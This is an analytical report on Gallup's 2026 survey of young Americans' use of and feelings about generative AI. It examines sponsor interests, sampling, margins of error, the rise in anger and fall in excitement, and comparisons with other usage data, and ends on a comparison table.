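# Gallup's 2026 survey of Gen Z and AI: more anger, less excitement, steady use

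## The survey and how to read its numbers

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* reports how young Americans use generative artificial intelligence (AI) and how they feel about it. Gallup published it on April 9, 2026 with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. About half of the 14- to 29-year-olds surveyed (51%) said they used AI daily or weekly, close to the figure from a year before. Their feelings changed much more. The share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. About four in ten felt anxious in both years.

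Generative AI is software that creates content, such as text or images, from a user's instructions. Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z (Gen Z), Americans born from 1997 to 2012, between February 24 and March 4, 2026 (the 2026 survey). The earlier figures come from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 3,465 people surveyed on March 6–13, 2025, when Gen Z was 13 to 28 years old (the 2025 survey). Both surveys took place at about the same point in the school year, which makes their results easier to compare.

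### The sponsors and their interests

Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation have surveyed Gen Z together since 2023, when Gallup (2023) announced a research panel to track the generation's mood and behaviour over time. The series is now called Voices of Gen Z. Its main survey is a yearly one on school, wellbeing and plans for the future, which reached its fourth year in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026). The AI surveys were added to the series, with GSV Ventures as a third partner.

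Descendants of Walmart founder Sam Walton and his wife Helen run the foundation, and education is one of its three fields. Some of its education money goes into AI. In May 2026 the Walton Family Foundation (2026) announced more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics. One recipient, Renaissance Philanthropy, is developing low-cost AI tools for struggling readers. Another, Modern Classrooms, will supply coaching and AI-enabled tools to 4,000 mathematics teachers. As an investment firm, GSV Ventures has a more direct stake. According to its *GSV Impact*, it has invested in more than 100 digital learning companies, and AI for teaching and learning is one of its investment themes.

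Both organisations therefore gain if schools take up AI and students welcome it. If that interest had biased the answers, we would expect Gen Z to look keener on AI than it is, but the survey found more anger and less excitement. This makes the finding somewhat more trustworthy. However, a foundation that pays for training and guidance can also benefit from evidence that young people lack them. The headline of the Walton Family Foundation's press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), was also more alarming than that of Gallup's article on the same data, *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026).

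The sponsors' interests are easiest to see in the recommendations. In 2025 Gallup addressed part of its advice to developers who wanted a wider market and to employers who wanted staff to learn AI. It suggested that clear rules on AI use would encourage more young people to take it up, based on a correlation between clear rules and higher AI use among students and workers. In 2026 Gallup urged employers and educators to prioritise "structured, purposeful AI engagement". Gallup did not consider in either set of recommendations whether schools or employers should use AI less, although in both years more respondents expected AI to harm their critical thinking than to help it.

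The partners' own statements also favor preparing young people to use AI. In Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), the press release for that year's survey, Jason Horne of GSV spoke of a responsibility to turn young people's "anxiety into agency" through training and clear policies. A year later, Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026) described knowing how to use AI as "no longer optional" and called for guardrails and AI literacy in schools. GSV's name is also on the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference that drew more than 7,000 people in April 2026, according to Arizona State University's *ASU leaders explore AI, access and the future of learning* (2026). One session there, ASU+GSV Summit's *Exposure≠Trust* (2026), discussed the survey and how to help Gen Z "get more comfortable" with a technology that makes it nervous. Before the Gallup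 surveys on AI began, Walton Family Foundation's *Teachers Believe AI Can Boost Classroom Creativity and Support Learning, Survey Finds* (2024) had similarly blamed a lack of training and guidance for holding back AI in classrooms.

That remedy may work, but the survey cannot show that it would. If anything, the national totals are discouraging, since the share of students who said their school had AI rules rose from 51% to 74% in the same year that excitement fell.

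The questions don't consistently favor a positive or negative view of AI. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI made them feel two unpleasant emotions, anxiety and anger, and two pleasant ones, excitement and hope. Gallup added curiosity in 2026. Other items have slanted wording, though not all in the same direction. One is a statement that AI tools can help people work faster, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given. Another asked how likely it was that AI designed mainly to speed up tasks would make learning more difficult, with no option to say it would make learning easier. If the wording stays the same, as it did for the four emotions, a slant distorts the level of an answer more than the change between two years. The emotion items also refer to "artificial intelligence" in general, so a respondent who agreed that it made them angry could have been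 thinking of a chatbot, fake videos or an employer's hiring software.

Sponsors can also shape a survey through its choice of subjects. The 2026 report covers school rules, access to tools and readiness for work at length, which are the sponsors' concerns, but has nothing on regulation or the electricity that data centres use. Gallup does not say in either report who drafted the questions. On its page for survey respondents, it says that it is committed to unbiased reporting and does not work with advocacy groups. The foundation also gives money to The 74, an education news site that covers its surveys, as the site disclosed at the end of a story carried by Boston 25 News (2026).

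### How Gallup found its respondents

Both surveys used the Gallup Panel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to answer occasional questionnaires. The panel is probability-based, meaning Gallup recruits members by random selection and takes no volunteers. Gallup contrasts this with opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up and nobody can calculate a given person's chance of being in the sample.

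Gallup recruits panel members by randomly selecting home addresses and telephone numbers, and only people it invites can join. The panel had 110,000 active members in June 2022, according to Gallup (2022). Gallup usually draws a sample of members that adjusts for groups who respond less often. For this survey, it sent the selected members a web questionnaire. Most surveys offer a small reward, about $5 on average. After collecting the answers, Gallup weights them so that respondents from under-represented groups count for more than those from over-represented groups.

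Random selection does not mean that most of the people selected take part. Gallup puts the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response to a one-week survey of adult members at about 40%. Multiplied together, those rates leave roughly four people in every hundred whom Gallup first approached. The figure for young adults is probably lower still. People under 30 leave the panel more often than others, and in one earlier study on racial equality, which Gallup describes, members aged 18 to 44 took part at a rate about 15 percentage points below the overall 42%. (A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages, so a fall from 36% to 22% is 14 points.)

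A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways that weighting fails to correct. People who fill in web surveys for gift cards may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and region. If so, the survey would overstate use of AI and understate anger at it. Gallup warns that leaving out people without internet access matters most when the topic is related to internet use. It keeps mail and telephone as alternatives for panel members who are offline, but it ran the AI surveys only on the web. This probably excluded few people, because few Americans in their teens and twenties are entirely offline, but the people it excluded are unlikely to use AI.

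Gallup stopped keeping children on the panel in about 2012, so it reaches teenagers through adult members who have said that a child aged 18 or younger lives in their household. In 2026, it obtained 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 this way, and the other 877, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. In 2025, it had 1,460 respondents from members' households and 2,005 who were panel members.

A teenager could therefore take part only if a parent was on the panel and willing to pass the survey on. This matters because, in the 2026 results, students' use of AI was closely tied to their parents' use. If parents who answer surveys use AI more than other parents do, the figures for teenagers will be too high. Weighting would only partly correct this. In its August 2026 survey from the same series, Gallup (2026) weighted both the young people and the parents to match national figures for gender,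 age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, none of which measures a household's interest in technology. The April report does not list its weighting variables, but they were presumably similar.

Reaching teenagers through their parents may also affect the answers. A 15-year-old who gets the questionnaire through a parent's account may wonder whether the parent will see the answers, and may report less AI use than is true, particularly for homework. Questions about feelings are less sensitive, although a teenager could repeat the family's opinions. Gallup could test for these effects by comparing 18-year-olds reached through a parent with those who are members themselves, but neither report includes that comparison. Gallup reached teenagers the same way in both years, so any resulting bias should affect the level of a figure more than its change between years.

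### Margins of error and the size of a real change

Gallup's figures would have been slightly different if it had happened to reach other people. The margin of error allows for this chance variation. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way would give a result within that margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. That gives 2.5 points for 1,572 people, but Gallup reports a larger margin of 3.6 points.

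Weighting accounts for the gap. Suppose that in a sample of 100 people, half count for 0.5 each and half for 1.5 each. The weights still add up to 100, but any oddity among the 50 people with the larger weight now has more influence on the result. The standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 10,000 divided by 125, or 80, so the weighted sample of 100 is as precise as an unweighted sample of 80.

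Gallup's published margin can also be used to estimate the survey's effective sample size. A simple random sample with a margin of 3.6 points would need (0.98 ÷ 0.036)² people, or roughly 740. The 1,572 weighted responses therefore provide about as much information as 740 unweighted ones, and the 3,465 responses from 2025 about as much as 1,670. Weighting ordinarily causes some loss of precision, and Gallup is right to include it in the margin. Langer Research, a polling firm, notes that many published polls leave it out and so understate their margins.

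A change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because both figures are subject to sampling error. Poynter, a journalism institute, teaches reporters to allow for sampling error when they write about change over time. If the samples are independent, the margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For all Gen Z, that is √(2.4² + 3.6²), or 4.3 points. A larger change is statistically significant, meaning that sampling chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

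The table shows the same sum for the two main groups. K-12 students are respondents still in school, up to the end of high school. Gen Z adults are those who have left school, whether they are in college, working or neither.

| Group | Respondents, 2025 | Respondents, 2026 | Margin, 2025 | Margin, 2026 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gen Z | 3,465 | 1,572 | ±2.4 | ±3.6 | 4.3 points |
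| K-12 students | 1,460 | 656 | ±3.3 | ±5.4 | 6.3 points |
| Gen Z adults | 2,005 | 916 | ±3.3 | ±4.6 | 5.7 points |

In the lower two rows, the number of K-12 students in 2025 equals the number of teenagers reached through their parents, but in 2026 Gallup counted 656 students and 695 such teenagers. Gallup may have separated students from adults slightly differently in the two years. The difference involves a few dozen 18-year-olds and can hardly affect the results.

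Anger rose nine points, about twice the 4.3 points needed for a change in the full sample to be statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true rise is probably between 5 and 13 points, and the true fall in excitement is probably between 10 and 18. These ranges are, if anything, too wide, because the published margins apply to answers near 50%, and margins shrink as answers approach 0% or 100%. At the levels of anger Gallup found, a change of 3.9 points would have been significant.

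The share who use AI daily or weekly went from 47% to 51%. That four-point difference falls just short of statistical significance, so Gallup calls use "essentially unchanged". The Walton Family Foundation's press release said growth had slowed to a crawl, which treats the increase as real but small. The data are consistent with either a modest rise or no rise.

Gallup is less careful elsewhere. Its key findings include a five-point increase, from 47% to 52%, in the share of K-12 students who think they will need AI skills for education after high school. The requirement for that group in the table is 6.3 points, so on the published margins the increase could be noise. Gallup also says that young men use AI more than young women, with 54% and 50% using it weekly. If each sex makes up about half of the sample, each figure has a margin of about 5 points, and the gap between them would have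 to reach about 7. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* criticizes readers of election polls for finding deep meaning in the smallest changes, and the same warning applies here.

In smaller groups, a change must be larger to be statistically significant. Daily users were 19% of respondents in 2025 and 22% in 2026. Gallup doesn't publish a margin of error for them, but scaling up the published margins gives about 5.5 points for 2025 and 7.7 for 2026, so a change between the years must be at least 9 to 10 points. The falls Gallup reports among daily users, 18 points in excitement and 11 in hope, both meet that threshold, though the fall in hope does so narrowly. A test at 95% confidence will also flag about one in twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. Because the report makes many comparisons, a result that barely meets the threshold is weaker evidence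 than it appears when viewed alone.

All these calculations treat the two samples as independent, but some people may have answered both surveys. Gallup does not say in either AI report whether anyone did, but it is possible because adult members can stay on the panel for years and receive two or three surveys a month. The Walton Family Foundation explained that for an earlier annual survey in the same series, parents whose child had answered in 2023 were asked to have the same child answer again.

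Overlap of this kind would make the thresholds too strict. When the same person answers twice, whatever is unusual about that person mostly affects both results and cancels out of the difference. Statistics agencies use this to measure small changes. StatsChat (2012), a New Zealand blog on statistics in the news, gives the example of that country's official labour force survey, which has to detect changes in unemployment much smaller than a few points and so does not rely on fresh independent samples of 1,000. Even if every 2026 Gallup respondent had also answered in 2025, with a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two answers, the threshold for the full sample would fall only from 4.3 points to about 3.6. The changes in anger, excitement and hope exceed both thresholds, and only borderline results such as weekly use could be interpreted differently.

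### Two snapshots of a group one year older

The April summit's session on the survey, ASU+GSV Summit's *The AI Paradox* (2026), described it as "longitudinal", a word researchers normally use for studies that follow the same individuals. Gallup's method sections describe two separate samples, and even if some people were in both, Gallup has published nothing that links one person's answers across the years. The surveys measure the balance of opinion in a generation at two moments. A fall in excitement from 36% to 22% could mean that 14 in every 100 young people lost their excitement and nobody gained any, or that 20 lost it and 6 gained it.

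Changes in who belongs to a group affect the results for daily users most. Daily users are less excited than they were last year, and some may have grown tired of AI. But the 2026 group also includes people who took up daily use during the year. If they did so because a job or a course required it, they could have lowered the average even if the longer-term daily users were as excited as before.

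The generation had also aged. Gallup kept the same birth years, so its age range moved from 13–28 to 14–29 and no younger children entered. Gallup found that 56% of K-12 students used AI at least weekly in 2026, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults. This eight-point gap is just above the 7.1 points needed for statistical significance, given the two groups' margins of error. Gen Z covers sixteen birth years, so about one-sixteenth of it finishes high school each year. If those young people switched from the students' rate to the adults' rate, weekly use across the generation would fall by about half a point.

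In the 2025 survey, 41% of middle school students used AI weekly, compared with 53% of high school students and 45% of adults. One birth year moving from middle school to high school would raise the overall share by about three-quarters of a point, while one leaving high school would lower it by half a point. Ageing alone therefore shifts the overall share by less than a point, and the direction is uncertain.

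Ageing could matter more for feelings. In 2025, according to the Walton Family Foundation, 53% of Gen Z adults said that AI made them anxious, compared with 21% of students. If people take on adult attitudes when they leave school, one birth year leaving school would raise anxiety by one-sixteenth of that 32-point gap, or two points, enough to account for the one-point rise between the surveys. If the gap instead reflects when people were born, ageing would change nothing. Ageing cannot explain the larger shifts on either assumption. Excitement fell by 14 points, but even if every student were excited about AI and no adult were, one birth year leaving school would lower the total by only about 6 points.

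## What young Americans said they felt about AI in 2025 and 2026

Gallup asked respondents how much they agreed with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." and ended with an emotion. They chose one of five answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The percentages Gallup compares across the two years include everyone who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Emotion | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Change needed |
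|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | 3.8 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | 3.5 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | 3.9 |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | 4.3 |
| Curious | not asked | 49% | – | – |

The last column applies the published margins of error to the level of each answer. Only anxiety changed by less than these margins, so its true level could have fallen by up to three points or risen by up to five.

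In 2025, anger was the least common of the four emotions, and the share of respondents who felt excited was 14 points higher than the share who felt angry. A year later, the angry share was nine points higher than the excited share. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup and a lead author of the 2026 report, told The New York Times that Gen Z "weren't particularly positive" in 2025 either, as The Jerusalem Post reported. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, also reported that young adults' concern is rising.

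Hrynowski also told Education Week that anger and anxiety were now "the most prevalent emotions" (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). That is true of the four emotions included in both surveys, but in the full 2026 list curiosity came first, at 49%. This shows that many young people are still interested in AI, though not necessarily that they view it favourably, since people can be curious about something they fear.

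The addition of "curious" to the list in 2026 may have affected the other answers and caused some of the 14-point fall in excitement. In 2025, a respondent who merely found AI interesting could express that only by agreeing with "excited" or "hopeful". In 2026, the same person could agree with "curious" and decline "excited". Knowing the order of the statements would help in judging this, but Gallup's report does not give it. The longer list could hardly explain why more people agreed with "angry".

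The combined percentages also do not show how strongly people felt. Gallup charted all five answers for 2026 but only the combined shares for 2025, so readers cannot tell whether anger became more intense as well as more common. Some of the fall in excitement may also come from people who became neutral rather than turning against AI, because a move from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" lowers the share as much as a move to "strongly disagree".

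### Mixed feelings

Respondents judged each statement separately, so one person could report several feelings, and the percentages add up to more than 100. Gallup calculated that in 2025, 26% of respondents felt only excitement or hope, 30% felt only anxiety or anger, and 17% felt at least one from each pair. The other 27% reported none of the four feelings.

Most of the young people who felt angry about AI in 2025 also felt anxious about it. That year, 41% were anxious and 22% were angry. Those shares add up to 63%, but only 47% felt at least one of the two emotions (the 30% with only negative feelings plus the 17% with mixed ones), so about 16% must have felt both. That is roughly three-quarters of those who were angry. Only about 6% of Gen Z was angry without being anxious.

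The 2026 report has no such breakdown, so it is unclear whether the new anger came from people who were also anxious. If about 6% were angry but not anxious, as in 2025, then adding the 42% who were anxious gives 48% with at least one negative feeling, almost exactly the 2025 figure. In that case, anger spread among anxious people. If all nine points of new anger instead came from people who were not anxious, the share with at least one negative feeling rose to about 57%. Gallup could find out by repeating its 2025 calculation.

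The decline in positive feeling is easier to establish. In 2025, 43% of respondents were excited or hopeful. In 2026, the excited and hopeful shares added up to 40%, so at most 40% felt either one. The real figure was probably much lower. If about three-quarters of hopeful respondents were also excited, as in 2025, it was about 27%.

### Users and non-users

Young people who used AI every day felt very differently about it from those who never used it. The table gives Gallup's 2026 figures for both groups. The middle column is an estimate for everyone who used AI weekly, monthly or every few months, calculated by subtracting the contributions of daily users and non-users from the total for all Gen Z.

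| Emotion in 2026 | Daily users (22% of Gen Z) | Less frequent users (60%) | Non-users (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | about 48% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | about 19% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | about 15% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | about 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | about 26% | 59% |

Non-users make up 19% of Gen Z but over a third of those who are angry about AI. 59% of non-users are angry, which accounts for about 11 percentage points of the 31% of Gen Z who are angry. Daily users account for about four points, and less frequent users, about 26% of whom are angry, account for the remaining 16. Nearly two-thirds of angry young people therefore use AI at least once every few months.

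In both surveys, the people who used AI most felt best about it. Some news coverage got this backwards. In the Fortune article *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn’t irrational*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the more young people engage with AI, "the worse they feel about it".

Gallup's data also don't show that using AI makes people like it. Gallup comes close to this conclusion when it describes a strong relationship between "familiarity with AI and more favorable perceptions". But the same pattern would appear if using AI had no effect on anyone's feelings and people who disliked it avoided it. Some young people do limit their use for such reasons. The newsletter The Up and Up asked its young readers what older generations misunderstand about their experience with AI, and published some of the answers in *ai anxiety core 🫠*. One student used AI to make practice problems in physics and calculus,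 but tried to limit this because of the water AI consumes.

In 2025, men, school students, and Asian and Black respondents used AI more than others did and felt better about it. Other differences between the groups, such as the work they do or what their friends think, could influence both use and feelings, creating a link between the two without either causing the other.

Young people's feelings about AI got worse between the surveys, even though they had another year of experience with it. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone makes people like AI, but it isn't conclusive. AI products, the job market and the news also changed that year, and feelings might have worsened more among people with less experience. Better evidence would come from following the same people as they started or stopped using AI, or from an experiment that randomly gave some people a reason to start.

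Hrynowski told Education Week that students become less anxious and angry, and more excited and hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to use AI. This may be true, but neither of Gallup's reports compares the feelings of students who had such guidance with those of students who didn't. Even that comparison might not show that guidance changed how students felt, because teachers who offer it may work in schools where students were already more comfortable with AI.

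### Whether daily users have become angrier

Daily users are still the most positive group, but less so than in 2025. The share who felt excited fell 18 points to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell 11 points to 38%, which implies 2025 figures of about 62% and 49%.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said "you can't blame that trend on the AI-averse", because daily users' feelings had worsened even more. Lichtenberg also pointed out that daily users had seen bigger drops than non-users. But only 10% of non-users were excited in 2025, so their figure could not have fallen by 18 points, as daily users' did. It fell to 4%, a relative drop of more than half, compared with less than a third among daily users.

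It is fairer to compare daily users with everyone else in Gen Z. Taking daily users out of the totals shows that excitement among the rest fell from about 30% to about 16%. That 14-point drop is smaller than the 18-point drop among daily users, but the difference is well within sampling error, so there is no good evidence that excitement fell further in either group.

Gallup's statements conflict on whether daily users also became angrier. The detailed findings in the 2026 report describe daily users' anxiety and anger as "statistically similar to last year's levels", as does Gallup's article on the survey. But the report's closing pages say that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users". Hrynowski went further, saying that the "super user group" was much less excited, much less hopeful and "more angry" in an interview with The 74, republished as Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly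 skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

The published figures support the more cautious statement. Anxiety among daily users did not rise; it was 29% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Anger was 18% in 2026, but Gallup has not published the 2025 figure for this group. The samples include so few daily users that an increase would have to be about seven points to be statistically significant. Gallup could therefore have correctly called the two anger figures statistically similar even if anger had risen from 12% to 18%.

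The conflict may have arisen because Hrynowski was describing a rise in anger within the sample that was too small to rule out chance, or because "frequent users" in the closing pages includes weekly users, whose anger may have risen more clearly. In CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026), Hrynowski said that swings of seven to ten points in one year were "not just noise". That holds for Gen Z as a whole, but a seven-point swing in anger among daily users would be borderline.

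Daily users can account for little of the overall rise in anger, from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. They contributed about four of the 31 points in 2026. If between 12% and 18% of them were angry in 2025, they contributed between two and three and a half of the 22 points that year, so their contribution grew by less than two points. At least seven of the nine points of new anger therefore came from people who used AI less often or not at all. The split between occasional users and non-users can't be calculated without 2025 anger figures for non-users.

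The share of Gen Z using AI daily grew from 19% to 22%, too small an increase for less enthusiastic newcomers to explain the whole fall in excitement among daily users. If everyone who used AI daily in 2025 had kept doing so and felt the same about it, and none of the newcomers were excited, the share of daily users who were excited would have dropped from 62% to about 54%. That is still ten points above the actual figure. Under the same assumptions, newcomers who weren't hopeful could account for about seven of the 11 points by which hope fell. Turnover was probably larger than the net growth, since some people will have stopped using AI daily, and it could have had a larger effect.

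### Differences by age, sex and race

Gallup published more about group differences in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025, adults, women, and White and multiracial respondents were more likely to feel anxious than excited, while school students, men, and Asian and Black respondents were more likely to feel excited. Gallup did not give percentages for most of these differences.

Young people's age, or stage of life, was at least as good a guide to their anxiety about AI as how often they used it. For 2025, the Walton Family Foundation reported a 32-point gap in anxiety between adults and students, larger than the 26-point gap between non-users and daily users in the same survey. Differences in use cannot explain much of the gap between adults and students, because the two groups used AI at fairly similar rates.

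The 2026 report does not break down the emotions by age, sex or race, and Walsh noted the lack of a comparison between students and older respondents. Two people close to the project have described differences by age, but neither gave numbers. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) quotes Hrynowski as saying that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest. The Up and Up, whose author receives support from the Walton Family Foundation, reported on the day of release that 14- to 21-year-olds were less anxious than those aged 22 and over.

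Both remarks fit the 2025 results, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But if the "oldest" group contained about 300 of the adults surveyed, its margin of error would be about eight points, so a modest lead over the next age group could be due to chance.

The remarks also describe who is angriest now, not whose anger has grown most. Hrynowski suggested to Axios that poor prospects for entry-level workers might be driving the increase. That explanation would be more plausible if anger had risen mainly among people in their twenties, who are looking for jobs or trying to keep them. If anger had risen just as much among 15-year-olds, the cause would probably be broader. Gallup has the answers by age for both years and could publish them.

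### What "angry" could mean

The survey did not ask respondents why AI made them angry. Gallup suggests that growing skepticism "may be related to" concerns about work and learning, which it measured with other questions. This is a reasonable guess. The same people answered all of these questions, so Gallup could partly test it by checking whether those who expect AI to harm their thinking are more likely to be angry. The report does not include that comparison.

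Hrynowski's "working theories" include worries about jobs. He also told The 74 that distrust of AI might be linked to what young people have learned about the harms of social media. Many respondents grew up while Vivek Murthy, then US surgeon general, was calling for a warning about social media use. If Hrynowski is right, some of the anger is directed at the technology industry and began before most respondents had used a chatbot.

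Young people's explanations vary a great deal. Answering a question from the newsletter The Up and Up, a 19-year-old in Pennsylvania objected to AI taking "our data, water, and resources". A 19-year-old in New York said older people did not understand how AI was affecting the chance of getting hired. An 18-year-old in Ohio thought AI was "an amazing thing" but was "mad at myself" for using it too much. These readers chose to respond, so their answers show the range of complaints but not how common each one is.

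At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a student, Gbemi Odebode, told CBS News that AI was great for research but objected to companies pushing it on consumers with little oversight. In The Irish Times' *‘More harmful than helpful’* (2026), a young man complained that AI "took the soul out of things" and that people around him were losing their ability to think and create. Beeban Kidron, a child safety campaigner in Britain's House of Lords, said in the same article that young people "feel rubbed out" because adults tell them to embrace the technology but also that there will be no jobs.

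A student like Odebode could agree that AI makes her angry, excited and hopeful at once. People can be angry at how companies sell AI without having a low opinion of what it can do, which is one reason anger and regular use can go together. A respondent who is angry about classmates cheating may even want to use AI more, to avoid falling behind.

The right response to the anger also depends on its cause. In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Stewart and Tanner (2026) drew on a range of surveys to identify four main concerns: thinking skills, jobs, relationships and the environment. They also pointed to a decade of falling trust in technology companies. They recommend regulation, including protections for workers, intellectual property and the environment. Gallup instead recommends that schools and employers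 help young people use AI well and explain how it is being used.

Gallup's approach might help a student who is angry because teachers forbid a tool that employers expect graduates to know, but it would do little for someone who objects to data centres or to the power of a few companies. The 31% figure does not show how many people are in each group. Gallup could find out by asking angry respondents for their main reason in its next AI survey, which CBS News expects in 2027.

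## How often young people use AI, in this survey and by other measures

Young people kept using AI while their enthusiasm for it fell. In both surveys, Gallup asked how often respondents used AI "in your daily life" and offered five answers, from daily to never.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19% | 22% |
| Weekly | 28% | 29% |
| Monthly or every few months | 32% | 31% |
| Never | 21% | 19% |

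The 31% in the third row of the 2026 column consists of 11% who used AI monthly and 20% who used it every few months. The last two figures for 2025 follow from Gallup's finding that 79% of respondents used AI at all. The 2026 column adds up to 101% because of rounding. In the text below, weekly use combines the daily and weekly answers.

### Whether use has levelled off

Gallup describes Gen Z's use as "plateauing", but this can only mean that Gallup did not detect growth, since the four-point rise in weekly use was within the margin of error. The true increase could have been as large as eight points.

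Two surveys of this size are good evidence against a surge in weekly use, but they could easily miss a modest, steady increase. If weekly use had truly risen by four points, Gallup would have had slightly less than an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a six-point rise, the chance would have been close to four in five.

Calling the trend a plateau, or a slowdown as the Walton Family Foundation does, also implies that use grew faster before, but neither of Gallup's reports gives an earlier growth rate for comparison. Two surveys a year apart show only the average rate of change between them. Gallup would have recorded the same two numbers if weekly use had risen until the summer and then fallen, or if it had stayed flat for nine months and then started rising.

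Frequency is also a coarse measure. A student who asked a chatbot one question a day in 2025 and spent three hours a day with it in 2026 would have answered "daily" both times. A daily user who had switched from checking homework to asking for advice about a friendship would also have given the same answer both years.

There is some evidence that people use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it, which a question about frequency would not measure. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers about which of their tasks they used AI for. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, while age explained little of the difference between workers. If the same is true outside work, young people could be relying on AI more each year without changing their answer to Gallup's question.

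### Which young people use it most

The table shows weekly use in the groups for which Gallup published figures in both years.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 65% | about 60% |
| Black | 52% | 57% |
| Hispanic | 45% | 52% |
| White | 42% | 47% |
| Male | 51% | 54% |
| Female | 44% | 50% |
| High school students | 53% | 56% (all K-12 students) |
| Gen Z adults | 45% | 48% |

Weekly use rose by three to seven points in every group except Asian respondents. These increases add little evidence of growth beyond the four-point rise in the total, because the groups overlap and together make up the whole sample. If Gallup happened to reach slightly too many AI users in 2026, that would raise the figures for most of the groups as well as the total.

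The changes within individual racial groups are too small to interpret. If Asian respondents were about 6% of the 2026 sample, their figure has a margin of error of around 15 points, and the apparent fall from 65% could easily be chance. The ranking of the four groups is more convincing because it was the same in both years.

Another survey supports part of that ranking. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 70% of Asian adults used chatbots, and that their higher use persisted after allowing for gender, age, income and education. But Black adults (49%) were hardly more likely than White adults (46%) to use chatbots, whereas Gallup found a ten-point gap in weekly use. Pew's figures include all adult ages, so the gap may exist only among the young. It could also be smaller than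 Gallup's figures suggest.

The seven-point difference between the sexes in 2025 was statistically significant, unlike the four-point difference in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that men and women were almost equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but 27% of men used them daily, compared with 20% of women. Men may therefore differ from women mainly in how often they use AI.

The closest comparison for students is between the 56% of K-12 students in 2026 and the 53% of high school students in 2025, a three-point rise, the same as among adults. Few of the 2026 students were still in middle school, because the youngest respondents had turned 14 by then.

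Several things could explain the link between students' AI use and their parents'. Parents may introduce their children to AI or pay for a subscription, or teenagers may show their parents how to use a chatbot. Income and education could also affect both students' and parents' use, and Gallup reports the link without adjusting for either.

### Gallup's comparison with the wider market

Gallup contrasts Gen Z's steady use with "broader market trends". It says workers' access to AI rose by 50% in 2025, and that the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in the same period. Its footnote cites only the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), a post by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

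The access figure appears to come from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which reports the same 50% increase, based on a survey of 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. In their companies, the share of workers with approved AI tools had grown from under 40% to around 60%. That is a rise of about 20 percentage points, or 50% relative to the starting level. Gen Z's weekly use rose by about 9% in the same relative terms.

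Deloitte found that fewer than 60% of workers with approved AI tools used them in their daily work, about the same share as a year earlier. The number of users still grew because more workers had access. But these figures come from executives describing what companies in many countries provide, and much of Gen Z is still at school.

The work-hours figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 that Bick, Blandin and Deming run. The *Real-Time Population Survey* page in ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's data archive, lists this series as starting in the last quarter of 2024, so the 4.1% starting point is slightly older than Gallup's wording implies.

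A more serious problem is that the series measures hours at work, while Gallup asked young people how often they use AI in daily life. Hours can grow even if the number of users doesn't. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose 39%, from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours involving AI rose 54%, from 4.1% to 6.3%, so the typical user was probably spending more time with it.

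In Gallup's 2025 survey, 59% of Gen Z adults used AI at least monthly in their daily lives, but only 30% used it that often for work.

The same economists, Bick, Blandin and Deming, publish a much closer match to Gallup's question. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work* (2026) tracks the share of all adults aged 18 to 64 who used the technology outside their jobs in the previous week. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026) measures how many used it outside work at all.

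| Measure | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z, weekly use (Gallup) | 47% | 51% | – |
| Adults 18–64, used last week outside work | 34.4% | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| Adults 18–64, any use outside work | 41.9% | 51.3% | 54.8% |

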